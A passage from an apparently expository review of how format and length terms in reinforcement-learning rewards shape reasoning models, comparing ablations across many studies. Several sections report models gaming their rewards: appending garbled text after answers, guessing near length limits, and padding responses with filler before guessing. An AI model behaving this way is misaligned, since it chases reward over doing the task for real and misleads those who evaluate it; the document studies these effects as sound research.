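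The best choice of training questions also depended on the template. With the R1 template, a narrow question set led to lower final accuracy. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much easier than the test questions, gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy. Liu and colleagues think that training mainly reinforces ways of reasoning the model already has when the template suits it, but must teach the model much more when the template is a poor match.

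This makes any outcome-only run harder to interpret, because the reward can rise as the model gets better at mathematics or as it adapts to the prompt. Adapting to the prompt probably contributed less in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used the general Qwen2.5 models rather than the mathematics versions and found that they mostly followed its prompt from the start. A fair baseline would still be the model's best result across several prompts before the run.

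*Magistral* (2025) reports that training Mistral's reasoning model was "quite sensitive" to the wording of the system prompt, which specified both format and language. Telling the model that its responses could be casual and of any length made them more varied, which helped it explore different solutions. This instruction isn't part of the reward formula, but it influences which solutions the model produces, and so which ones the reward can reinforce.

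Liu and colleagues also used correctness as the only reward. They trained the 7B model with the Qwen-Math template for 27 hours on eight A100 processors, which raised its AIME 2024 score with that template from 16.7% to 43.3%. Their method improved Llama-3.2-3B only slightly, but much more after they further pretrained it on mathematical text.

### Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model

If strong base models can learn without reward shaping, larger ones might need even less help. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Ring-Zero*, based on experiments with models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 and the larger one scored 89.1%. After two more stages, the larger model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, compared with 89.8% to 98.3% for the leading models listed in the paper.

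Tang and colleagues found that they had to give the 104B model a hand-designed reward to make it organize its solutions and check its own work. The trillion-parameter model began to number its steps, compare methods and check results without one. They conclude that scale makes these hand-crafted aids redundant, and call this a case of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human ingenuity.

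They say that the larger model did this without "any explicit supervision or auxiliary rewards". That cannot be literally true of the reward they describe, which they say they used throughout training:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Each term is 0 or 1, so the required tags counted as much as a correct answer. A fairer claim is that the trillion-parameter model needed no extra reward for numbering its steps or checking its work. Tang and colleagues did not test whether it needed the format reward. They ran all their ablations on the smaller model to save computation.

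Even the narrower claim is hard to assess. Tang and colleagues do not give a formula for the hand-designed reward or compare 104B runs with and without it. They also say they compared the two sizes under identical training configurations, which is hard to reconcile with an extra reward for the smaller model, unless they used it only in other runs. Their printed examples do show the larger model organizing and checking its work. But with only two sizes and no matched comparison of rewards, the results cannot show how much of the difference comes from scale.

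Tang and colleagues also relied on a good deal of human design outside the reward. In the first stage, they raised the response limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 in steps. They then chose the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model remove passages it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. They also needed a KL penalty, at least at first. Without one, the 104B model's reward collapsed as small numerical differences built up between the software that generated the responses and the software that updated the model. Hu and colleagues got their best results without a KL term, so its value seems to depend on the rest of the training system.

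### Guessing when space runs out

Tang and colleagues noticed that the trillion-parameter model sometimes abandoned a difficult solution and guessed when it seemed to be nearing its length limit. When asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal, for example, it stopped counting and guessed 20. They explain that a guess might be right, whereas a badly formatted response gets no reward.

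This explanation implies that a correct answer counted only if it was in the right layout. Under the formula alone, a correct answer in the wrong layout would still earn 1. But if the verifier read answers only from the proper tags, an unfinished response would earn 0, a finished wrong one 1, and a finished correct one 2.

With those rewards, guessing is rewarded even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average under a gate alone, but 1.05 with the format reward. The format reward may therefore have encouraged guessing far more than the small chance of success did, although an experiment without the format reward would have to confirm this.

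### A loose format rule and a strict one

Tang and colleagues also compared two format rules on the 104B model. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning, and the answer could follow in any form. The strict rule also required tags around the answer and allowed no text after them.

Under the loose rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. When Tang and colleagues read the responses, they found the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. Under the strict rule, the model stopped properly, so they used that rule in every stage.

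The loose rule failed because it did not penalize anything the model wrote after the answer. A correct answer followed by a page of nonsense received the same reward as one that ended cleanly. GRPO-style training then gave the same positive advantage to every token in the response, including the nonsense. Tang and colleagues' first-stage loss probably made this worse, since it gives longer correct responses more total weight.

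This is good evidence that a format rule should specify where a response ends. It is weaker evidence for a format bonus, because both runs had one. Tang and colleagues explain that the strict rule gave credit only to properly terminated responses, and a gate could impose that condition without rewarding layout. They also changed the answer tags and the required ending at the same time, although the garbled text suggests that the ending mattered more.

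Allowing text after the closing answer tag does not always cause problems. The reward rule that Hu and colleagues describe does not penalize such text either, yet they report steady training.

### Recipes that keep extra terms

Some recent recipes still reward format explicitly. *CAS* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, combines exact-match accuracy with a format term that depends on whether the answer is right. A correct response loses 0.2 if it breaks the format rules, while a wrong one gains 0.2 if it follows them all, or 0.1 if only its answer tags are correct. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the partial credit is meant to guide the model toward the right format.

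| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, valid format | 1.0 |
| Correct, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.2 |
| Wrong, invalid format but with answer tags | 0.1 |
| Wrong, neither | 0 |

This scheme is nearly the same as an ordinary format bonus. Apart from the row worth 0.1, the rewards equal 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for a valid format. The scheme penalizes a formatting mistake in a correct response less than a gate would. Every correct response still earns more than any wrong one.

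A format reward can also constrain the reasoning itself. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on video question answering, gives a format score of 0.5 for the basic tags and 1.0 only if the reasoning also follows a set of required steps. It adds this score to rewards for accuracy, brevity and overlap with the reference. Requiring particular reasoning steps is the kind of constraint that DeepSeek wanted to avoid in R1-Zero.

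Other extra reward terms are meant to make responses easier to read. Mistral wanted its model to reason in the user's language, but in early experiments the responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added a reward of 0.1 when a classifier found the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer. *Magistral* reports that this almost eliminated language mixing while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 had lowered performance slightly. But DeepSeek's reward could be as high as 1, and Mistral had also changed its training data, so the difference in the effect on performance may have little to do with language consistency itself.

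## Experiments that add or remove a format reward

Several teams have trained the same model with and without a format reward, and the results so far conflict. Removing the reward helped in mathematics experiments, made little difference in two visual tasks, and hurt in two tasks where the model has to work through set stages. In the largest comparison, on search agents, some models improved and others got worse.

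### A penalty for missing boxes

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families with GRPO, using about 8,000 mathematics problems per model and eight rollouts per problem. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every model improved. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

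They then trained these two models with a reward of −1 for any response that did not follow a required format, such as putting the final answer in a box.

| Response | Correctness only | With the format penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, unboxed | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, unboxed | 0 | −1 |

Under the penalty, a correct answer without a box scores less than a wrong answer with one. Suppose a model that seldom uses boxes produces two correct unboxed answers, one wrong boxed answer and five wrong unboxed ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, the two correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. With the penalty, the wrong boxed answer gets +2.65 and all the others, including the correct ones, get −0.38. The update therefore trains the model to produce more responses like the wrong boxed one.

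This rule is much harsher than an ordinary format bonus. Adding 1 to every score in the right-hand column gives 2, 0, 1 and 0, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The penalty is therefore equivalent to rewarding correct answers only when they are properly formatted, plus a format bonus as large as the reward for correctness.

Llama-3.1-8B, which had trouble following the format, soon began to write much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Zeng and colleagues explain that training centered on the format and the model failed to learn how to answer correctly. They don't report how often it boxed its answers during the run, so it is unclear whether it never learned the format or learned it without improving at mathematics.

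The prompt may also have contributed. Zeng and colleagues normally gave Llama-3.1-8B a simple prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning, because prompts that also asked for a boxed answer made weaker models produce irrelevant text and destabilized their training. They don't say which prompt they used with the penalty. If they used the simple one, the model lost reward for not boxing its answer, even though the prompt hadn't asked it to.

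Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, yet the penalty for unboxed answers eventually lowered its accuracy and shortened its reasoning. If the model seldom omitted the box, penalizing correct unboxed answers can't explain much of this, but the length limit might. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and a response cut off before its final answer has no box. Such a response earns 0 when only correctness is rewarded, the same as a finished wrong answer, but −1 with the penalty. The penalty would therefore discourage long attempts, which fits the shorter reasoning, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

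Developers could instead teach the format through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but that had drawbacks too. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for different numbers of steps, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The best average accuracy was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps, 44.6% after 20 and 38.9% after 200. They think imitating the examples made the model explore less. The data covered far more than formatting, so a few examples chosen only to teach the boxed-answer format might do less harm.

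They advise making sure that answers can be checked but otherwise leaving the model free to explore. The experiment supports avoiding a severe format penalty, but it did not test a small bonus that leaves the reward for a correct unboxed answer largely intact.

### Two visual tasks where removal made little difference

In *STVG-R1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text, images and video, to search a video for the person or object described in a sentence. Software first labels the objects with numbers. The model then gives the number of the right object and the start and end times of the described event.

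The reward had three parts of equal weight. The model earned up to 1 for the overlap between its time interval and the true one, 1 for naming the right object if that object appeared in the predicted interval, and 1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags. Correct formatting could therefore provide a third of the maximum reward.

Removing the format reward left the training curves nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which could already use the tags that their prompt also described. The way GRPO calculates advantages supports this explanation, since a bonus that all eight rollouts earn cancels out, whatever its weight.

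The evidence consists of training curves, and Zhang and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the run without the format reward. They also don't report how often the model used the tags before training.

In *TPRU*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to improve the same starting model's understanding of image sequences. The tasks included putting shuffled frames in order and choosing a missing frame. Accuracy on their 461-question test rose from 50.3% to 75.7% with the format reward and to 74.4% without it.

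That is a difference of six questions. The standard error of a score on a test of this size is about two percentage points, so the format reward may have had no effect on accuracy. Even if the whole difference is real, training without the format reward achieved about 95% of the improvement.

### Search agents

In a search agent, the model writes a query between search tags, and a program runs the search and inserts the results between information tags. The model can then reason about the results and search again. If it gets the search tags wrong, the program doesn't run the query, so the model has to answer from memory.

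Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested a format reward on these agents. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in three sizes and trained each with both PPO and GRPO, which gave them 12 comparisons. They define the reward case by case, but it comes to a weighted sum:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,C + \lambda F$$

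Here *C* is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference, and *F* is 1 if the response passes the format check. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. With a weight of 0.2, a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.8 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2.

The strict format check requires the model to reason before every search and before the final answer, write nothing between the tagged sections, and stop after the answer. It doesn't require a search, so a response that reasons briefly and guesses can pass. The reward therefore encourages a usable layout without directly encouraging searches.

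The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven question-answering datasets, first with the outcome reward alone and then with the format reward added.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 → 38.9 | 31.2 → 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 → 33.4 | 33.6 → 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 → 43.4 | 35.0 → 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 → 37.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 → 45.9 | 46.2 → 49.1 |
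| 14B instruct | 43.3 → 45.6 | 44.6 → 47.1 |

The format reward improved final performance in only eight of the 12 comparisons, though Jin and colleagues write that it does so "consistently". The results better support their claim that it helps base models most. Base models gained 4.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 for instruction-tuned models. The average gain for base models shrank as model size increased, from about 8 points at 3B to 4 at 7B and less than 1 at 14B.

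The format reward helped the 3B base models most on questions that require combining several facts. On the four datasets of such questions, accuracy rose by an average of 13 points with PPO and 11 with GRPO, compared with only 2 points for either method on the three datasets of simpler questions. This would be expected if the format reward helped the models search, read the results and search again. But the 7B base model trained with GRPO improved by similar amounts on both kinds of question, so better handling of repeated searches can't be the whole explanation.

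These comparisons slightly favour the format reward because Jin and colleagues tried four weights for it and kept the best one for each model size, while the outcome reward had no comparable setting to tune. If four equally good settings differ only by chance, the best result will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean. This could explain some of the smaller gains, but probably not those of 7 or 8 points.

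Jin and colleagues also report that larger format weights made training converge faster. Their evidence is the training reward, which is hard to compare across weights if it includes the format term. With a weight of 0.8, a model that always follows the format but never answers correctly gets a reward of 0.8, so its reward could rise quickly without it getting any better at answering questions. A plot of accuracy over the course of training would be better evidence of faster learning.

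The final scores also don't show whether the format reward made training more stable. When a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues used the last checkpoint from before the collapse. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it means the table doesn't distinguish runs that stopped early from runs that finished.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding successful searches. On top of the format reward, a well-formatted response with a wrong final answer earned another 0.1 if the correct answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. This lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and raised it by 0.3 in the fourth. Larger retrieval rewards did more harm. They suggest that the outcome reward already encourages useful searches, because finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely. They also suspect that rewarding exact text matches in the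 passages may constrain how the model searches.

### When the model has to maintain its own structure

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer search questions without a search engine. The model writes a query between search tags as usual, but then writes the "results" itself from memory. The reasoning, queries, results and answer form one continuous response.

Removing the format reward from self-search training lowered accuracy and let response length grow out of control. With a real search engine, a malformed query returns nothing, so the model has a reason to use the tags correctly. In self-search, no outside program responds to the query, so the model can depart from the sequence of stages without losing access to information. The format reward may have been the main thing keeping the model to that sequence.

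Longer responses are unlikely to be useful here. Before training, Fan and colleagues found that giving Qwen3 models more tokens for reasoning did not improve their self-search answers, probably because these questions depend more on knowledge than on long deduction. Prompting models to reconsider their answers didn't help either with the same total number of tokens. The runaway length also resembles the garbled endings that Ring-Zero produced under its loose format rule, which didn't penalize text after the answer.

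*Think Twice* reports a related failure in a model trained to judge responses in two stages, called branching and rethinking. Without the format check, the model began to skip its reasoning. A correctness reward may do little to reinforce a judge's reasoning, because a verdict has few possible values. A judge that guesses between two responses, for example, earns half the maximum reward on average, whereas a mathematics model that guesses almost always earns 0. The judge's reasoning has to improve on guessing by enough to survive training.

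This makes the format check useful for more than tidy output, but the check can only require the model to fill in the reasoning section. It doesn't measure whether the reasoning affected the verdict.

### Format reward without correctness

In an experiment on tool calling, researchers removed the correctness reward and kept the format reward. A 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 67.1 with the format reward alone and 67.4 with the full reward. F1 combines the share of the model's outputs that are correct with the share of the correct outputs that it produces.

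Format is a large part of the task in tool calling, because a program can't execute a call with a missing bracket or misnamed field, even if the model has chosen the right tool. Learning to write valid calls can therefore raise the score even if the model gets no better at choosing tools. The comparison shows that the correctness reward added little once the format reward was there, but not how much either reward improved the starting model. It also isn't evidence that a correctness reward would be unnecessary on tasks where a well-formed answer can easily be wrong.

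### The results side by side

The table lists the effect of including a format term, except in the tool-calling row, which compares format alone with the full reward.

| Study | Model and task | Format term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | −1 for breaking the format | Training collapsed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −1 for breaking the format | Lower accuracy and shorter reasoning late in training |
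| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finding objects in video | Bonus of 1, out of a maximum reward of 3 | Nearly identical training curves |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image sequences | Format reward | 75.7% with it, 74.4% without |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 3B to 14B, search | Weight of 0.2 or 0.4 | Average gain of 4.0 points; higher in 5 of 6 comparisons |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 instruct, 3B to 14B, search | Weight of 0.2 or 0.4 | Average gain of 0.1 points; higher in 3 of 6 comparisons |
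| Fan and colleagues | Self-search | Format reward | Higher accuracy and controlled length |
| *Think Twice* | Judging responses in two stages | Format check | Model kept its reasoning |
| Tool-calling experiment | 4B model | Format reward alone | F1 of 67.1, against 67.4 with the full reward |

Zeng, Jin and the *STVG-R1* team do not report repeating their ablations with different random seeds. A difference of one or two points between two runs could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B and the largest gains in the search experiments, though even a collapse may not happen in every run.

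### How much starting compliance explains

A partly correct explanation for these mixed results is that a format reward helps models that don't yet follow the format and does nothing for those that do. With eight rollouts per question, a model that follows the format half the time produces both well-formatted and badly formatted responses in 99% of groups, but a model that follows it 99% of the time does so in only 8%. In the other groups, every response gets the same format reward, so it cancels out.

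The figure is also 8% if the model follows the format 1% of the time. A bonus can't easily teach a format that the model almost never produces, so it should most affect models that sometimes follow the format.

The *STVG-R1* result fits this account, as does the difference between base and instruction-tuned search agents. *TPRU* may fit too, since it used the same starting model as *STVG-R1*. But Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the claim that a format reward helps models that struggle to follow the format. It struggled, and the reward made its training worse.

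The reward rules better explain that difference. In the search experiments, a correct answer in the wrong format received 0.6 or 0.8, more than a wrong answer in the right format. In the mathematics experiments, it received −1, the lowest possible reward. A format term has more effect when the model initially follows the format poorly, but whether that effect is good or bad depends partly on how the term is designed.

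Another of Jin and colleagues' experiments shows that a mild format reward may not be enough. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long-form reasoning, to use the search engine. It was slow to start searching, which they attribute to its weak instruction following. With a format weight of 0.2, the distilled model reached an average of 34.4% with PPO and collapsed to 10.0% with GRPO, while the ordinary 7B base model reached 43.4% and 42.0%. They did not train the distilled model without the format reward, so the reward may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

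Most of the evidence about format compliance is indirect. Zeng, Jin and *STVG-R1* describe their starting models as better or worse at following the format, but none gives the percentage of responses that complied before training. Hu and colleagues plotted compliance while training Open-Reasoner-Zero, but they had no matching run with a format reward. Measuring compliance before training would take little work, because the program that assigns the format reward can also check a few hundred responses from the starting model.

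### Whether the task needs the structure, and how much to reward it

The format reward was most useful where later parts of a response depended on earlier ones. A search agent needs valid queries to get information, and self-search and two-stage judging both require the model to finish one stage before starting the next. In mathematics, putting the final answer in a box only helps the checker find it. A less strict checker could find answers without the box, and this wouldn't change how the model solves the problem.

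A separate reward for structure may be unnecessary even when the structure itself is needed. The 7B base search agent trained with PPO scored 43.1% without the format reward and 43.4% with it. Using the tags correctly gave the model information that made correct answers more likely, so it could learn the tags indirectly from the outcome reward. This indirect signal seems to have been too weak for the 3B base models, perhaps because they answered fewer questions correctly even when they searched.

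Jin and colleagues varied the weight of the format bonus when training the 7B base model with PPO. A small weight had little effect, and a very large one lowered accuracy. A large weight may be harmful because, under their formula, any weight above 0.5 gives a wrong answer in the right format more reward than a correct answer in the wrong format. At a weight of 0.8, the first earns 0.8 and the second earns 0.2.

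The best weight in this sweep improved the final score by only 0.3 points. The sweep used only PPO, and the best weight may be different under GRPO, which rescales small bonuses.

A stronger test would use one base model and vary the prompt to change how often the model follows the format. Researchers could train the model with each prompt under three separate conditions (no format term, a small format bonus or a strict format gate) and repeat every run with several seeds. Because prompts also affect accuracy, they would have to measure both accuracy and compliance before training. They could then see whether a format term helps by teaching a missing layout, by improving the reasoning through that layout, or only by letting the checker recognize more correct answers.

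## Experiments that add or remove a length term

Training can make a model's responses longer or shorter even if the reward ignores length. This is partly because developers have to choose how the loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimizes in each update, combines tokens from responses of different lengths.

A token-level loss gives every token the full advantage of its response, so a 4,000-token response has four times as much influence on the update as a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. A response-level loss first averages over the tokens within each response, so both responses have equal influence and each token of the longer one counts a quarter as much as a token of the shorter one. The original GRPO uses a response-level loss, and DAPO uses a token-level one.

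Neither loss favours length in every case. If the long response is right, a token-level loss reinforces it four times as strongly as the short one, but if it is wrong, the loss discourages it four times as strongly. A response-level loss penalises each token of a long wrong answer less, because it spreads the same penalty over more tokens. Liu and colleagues left the division by response length out of Dr. GRPO to remove this bias. The formulas show that averaging within responses spreads the penalty, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes this effect to the token-level loss and recommends averaging within responses when they gradually get longer.

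Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, observed the leniency when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a response-level loss. The model's wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones, and training was unstable. Training with the same loss was stable for a distilled model whose responses to a given question varied much less in length.

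### Ring-Zero's growing responses

Tang and colleagues compared the two losses on their 104B model. Responses grew much longer with the token-level loss and stayed about the same length with the response-level loss. They used the token-level loss in the first stage because the base model's responses were short and they wanted longer ones.

Responses grew longer than the questions required. Tang and colleagues found that they kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. They call this "length inertia" and attribute it to the extra weight that the token-level loss gives to long responses. That can't be the direct cause on the easiest questions, because when all 16 rollouts in a group earn the full reward, their advantages are 0. The tendency probably carried over from harder questions, where longer attempts succeeded more often.

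A larger response limit had a similar effect. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model's responses were nearly twice as long on average as with 16,000, but the reward was only slightly higher. The model used the extra tokens on easier problems too, although it could solve about two-thirds of the problems in the data within 4,000 tokens.

Tang and colleagues solved this without putting a length penalty in the reward. They fine-tuned the base model on the shortened correct solutions described earlier, then continued reinforcement learning with the response-level loss. For the trillion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage. On AIME problems that it and four other leading models all solved, the model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the others. They also removed the KL penalty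 in the second stage and trained for longer, so the accuracy gain can't be attributed to shortening alone.

In the third stage, the model learned three modes with different response limits, which users select through the system prompt. The low mode scored 68.8% on AIME 2026 and averaged 2,353 tokens per response across the benchmarks. The medium mode scored 90.8% with 8,085 tokens, and the high mode 91.4% with 20,817. Moving from low to medium therefore added 22 points with about 5,700 more tokens per response, while moving from medium to high added less than one point with about 12,700 more.

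### When a penalty outweighs accuracy

These figures show why the size of a length penalty matters. Suppose that 4,000 extra tokens raise a model's accuracy on a question from 40% to 60%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the longer response earns 0.2 more on average. If the reward also subtracts $\lambda$ for every 1,000 tokens, the longer response pays better only when

$$0.60 - 0.40 > 4\lambda$$

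The break-even penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Above that, the short answer earns a higher expected reward, so training favours the less accurate way of responding. On a harder question, where the same 4,000 tokens raise accuracy from 1% to 4%, the break-even penalty is only 0.0075. On a question the model gets right either way, any penalty favours the short answer, as it should. The same penalty can therefore remove unnecessary tokens on easy questions and discourage useful reasoning on hard ones.

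Penalizing length only in correct answers raises the threshold. If the short response has 1,000 tokens and the long one 5,000, their average rewards are $0.4(1-\lambda)$ and $0.6(1-5\lambda)$, which are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.077. Developers can also penalize only the tokens beyond a set number. In the 30B experiments of *ReSPO* (2026), a correct answer received +1 and a wrong one −1, with a penalty that began at 4,096 tokens and reached 1 at 8,192. Under that rule, a 20-point gain in accuracy raises the average reward by 0.4. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens adds a penalty of only 0.22, which is less than that gain, but going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds 0.95, which is more.

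### Judges that prefer long answers, and models that stop explaining

When no program can check an answer, teams often use a second model as a judge, and such judges tend to give long answers higher scores. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* describes this problem in training Qwen3-8B-Base on a mix of verifiable and open-ended tasks. A judge scored each open-ended answer from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length.

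The team added two length penalties, each of which can take about 2 points off the judge's score. One starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum at a difference of 2,048. The other starts when the answer passes 1,024 tokens. With both in place, answers were shorter and the reasoning grew along with them.

The team reports only lengths for this ablation, so the results don't show whether the answers or the reasoning improved. A model can also avoid the penalty on the difference by padding its reasoning, so longer reasoning is weak evidence of better reasoning. Even with the penalties in place, the reasoning and the answers both grew sharply after about 50 updates when the team trained only on open-ended tasks. Mixing in mathematics and science questions kept the growth gradual.

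Other models drift towards answers that are too short. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about images, using rules to check answers where possible and a learned reward model elsewhere. The accuracy reward rose during training, but responses kept shrinking and were often incomplete. They therefore penalized any wrong answer shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. This makes very short wrong answers score lower than longer wrong ones, without penalizing short correct answers.

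The penalty stopped the shrinkage. Its effect on accuracy, averaged over three training runs, was mixed.

| Benchmark | Without the length term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| MathVista | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| MMMU | 48.0% | 47.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.1% | 31.6% |

The length term stabilized output length but did not make the model more accurate overall. The model averaged 43.1% over all five benchmarks both with and without the term, although Gulhane and Indurthi emphasize the gains on MathVerse and MathVista.

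Responses can become too short under one reward and too long under another, even in the same project. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing when GRPO rewarded only the outcome. When it also rewarded the reasoning, but without a length penalty, they grew until training became unstable. Adding the penalty kept their length steady.

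### Three length rewards on subjective tasks

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested several length terms on the same problem. They used yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines, and took human annotators' verdicts as correct. When they trained models with GRPO and a correctness reward, average response length fell sharply after about 70 updates, which they call "reasoning collapse". As with the two-stage judge in *Think Twice*, the likely reason is that guessing a yes-or-no verdict already earns a good deal of reward.

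They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two of the tasks with three length terms. The first was a bonus for every additional token, with no limit. The second was a penalty for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens, whether or not the verdict was correct. The third was a bonus, given only to correct answers shorter than 1,000 tokens, that grew with length to a maximum of about 0.2. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no"), with the approximate response length in brackets.

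| Training | Query sensitivity | Whether a title answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 (300) | 0.539 (280) |
| Correctness only | 0.749 (170) | 0.519 (150) |
| Unlimited length bonus | 0.210 (8,192) | 0.185 (8,192) |
| Penalty below 1,000 tokens | 0.760 (990) | 0.525 (950) |
| Bonus for longer correct answers | 0.851 (980) | 0.572 (960) |

With the unlimited bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the length limit. With the penalty for short responses, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Only the model trained with the bonus for correct answers scored higher than the untrained model. The scores are averages over five runs, which differed little.

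Response lengths in the last two rows were nearly identical, but F1 on query sensitivity differed by 0.09, so length alone did not produce the improvement. Dong and colleagues conclude that tying the bonus to correctness made the model use its extra tokens for reasoning. This may be right, but on a yes-or-no task, a model that pads its response and then guesses still earns the bonus about half the time. The two length terms also differ when every verdict in a group is wrong, because the penalty for short responses still rewards length while the bonus for correct answers has no effect.

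These results don't establish that subjective tasks need long reasoning, because Dong and colleagues did not report a model trained to give the verdict directly. Such a model would use less compute and might do as well. The correctness reward lowered Qwen's score on three of the four tasks, but it improved Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on all four.

### Length terms in mathematics

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the length term on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and changed only the reward, which always included a format term. The table shows MATH-500 results after 1,200 updates, except for the run without a length term, for which it shows the best result, reached after 1,000 updates.

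| Length term | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| None | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same bonus, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same bonus, plus a term on wrong answers with weight 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| The same bonus, plus a term on wrong answers with weight 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| Penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
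| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers (ACOER) | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Even without a length term, responses became 26% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Most of the length terms shortened them much further but eventually ruined the model. ACOER, the method Lee and colleagues propose, avoided this. It gives only correct answers a bonus for brevity, measured against the recent average length of correct answers, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops.

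ACOER used about half as many tokens as training without a length term and reached practically the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the small differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% before training to 74.6% with ACOER, so using fewer tokens may have reduced accuracy where long reasoning matters most.

The penalty on all answers was about 0.037 per 1,000 tokens, which is below the break-even point in the earlier example. Applying the reward formula to the test results, without the format term, gives a rough average of 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 updates and 0.66 after 1,200. By this estimate, the collapsed model's reward was lower than it had been at 400 updates, and slightly lower than before training.

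GRPO's normalization probably explains how a weight of 0.01 could do as much damage as 0.10. When every answer in a group is wrong, the weight of a length penalty cancels out, just as the weight of a format bonus does, so a difference of a few tokens can produce a full-sized advantage. No advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16, however, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to go further and say that the advantages can grow without limit as the lengths converge.

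They conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. All eight of their runs with such a term collapsed, compared with one of six without it. However, the formula printed for the 0.01 and 0.10 runs gives longer wrong answers more reward, while their explanation depends on those answers getting less. Unless the formula is a misprint, the explanation doesn't fit those runs. The bonus for short correct answers also caused a collapse on its own in one of two attempts. Groups in which every answer is correct have the same weakness, since only the bonus then separates the rollouts.

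### Whether shorter answers are more accurate

A length penalty could also improve accuracy if unrestricted training makes responses too long. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One of their methods, ALP, penalizes length more on questions the model usually gets right, so it is less likely to discourage useful work on hard ones. With the best ALP setting, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

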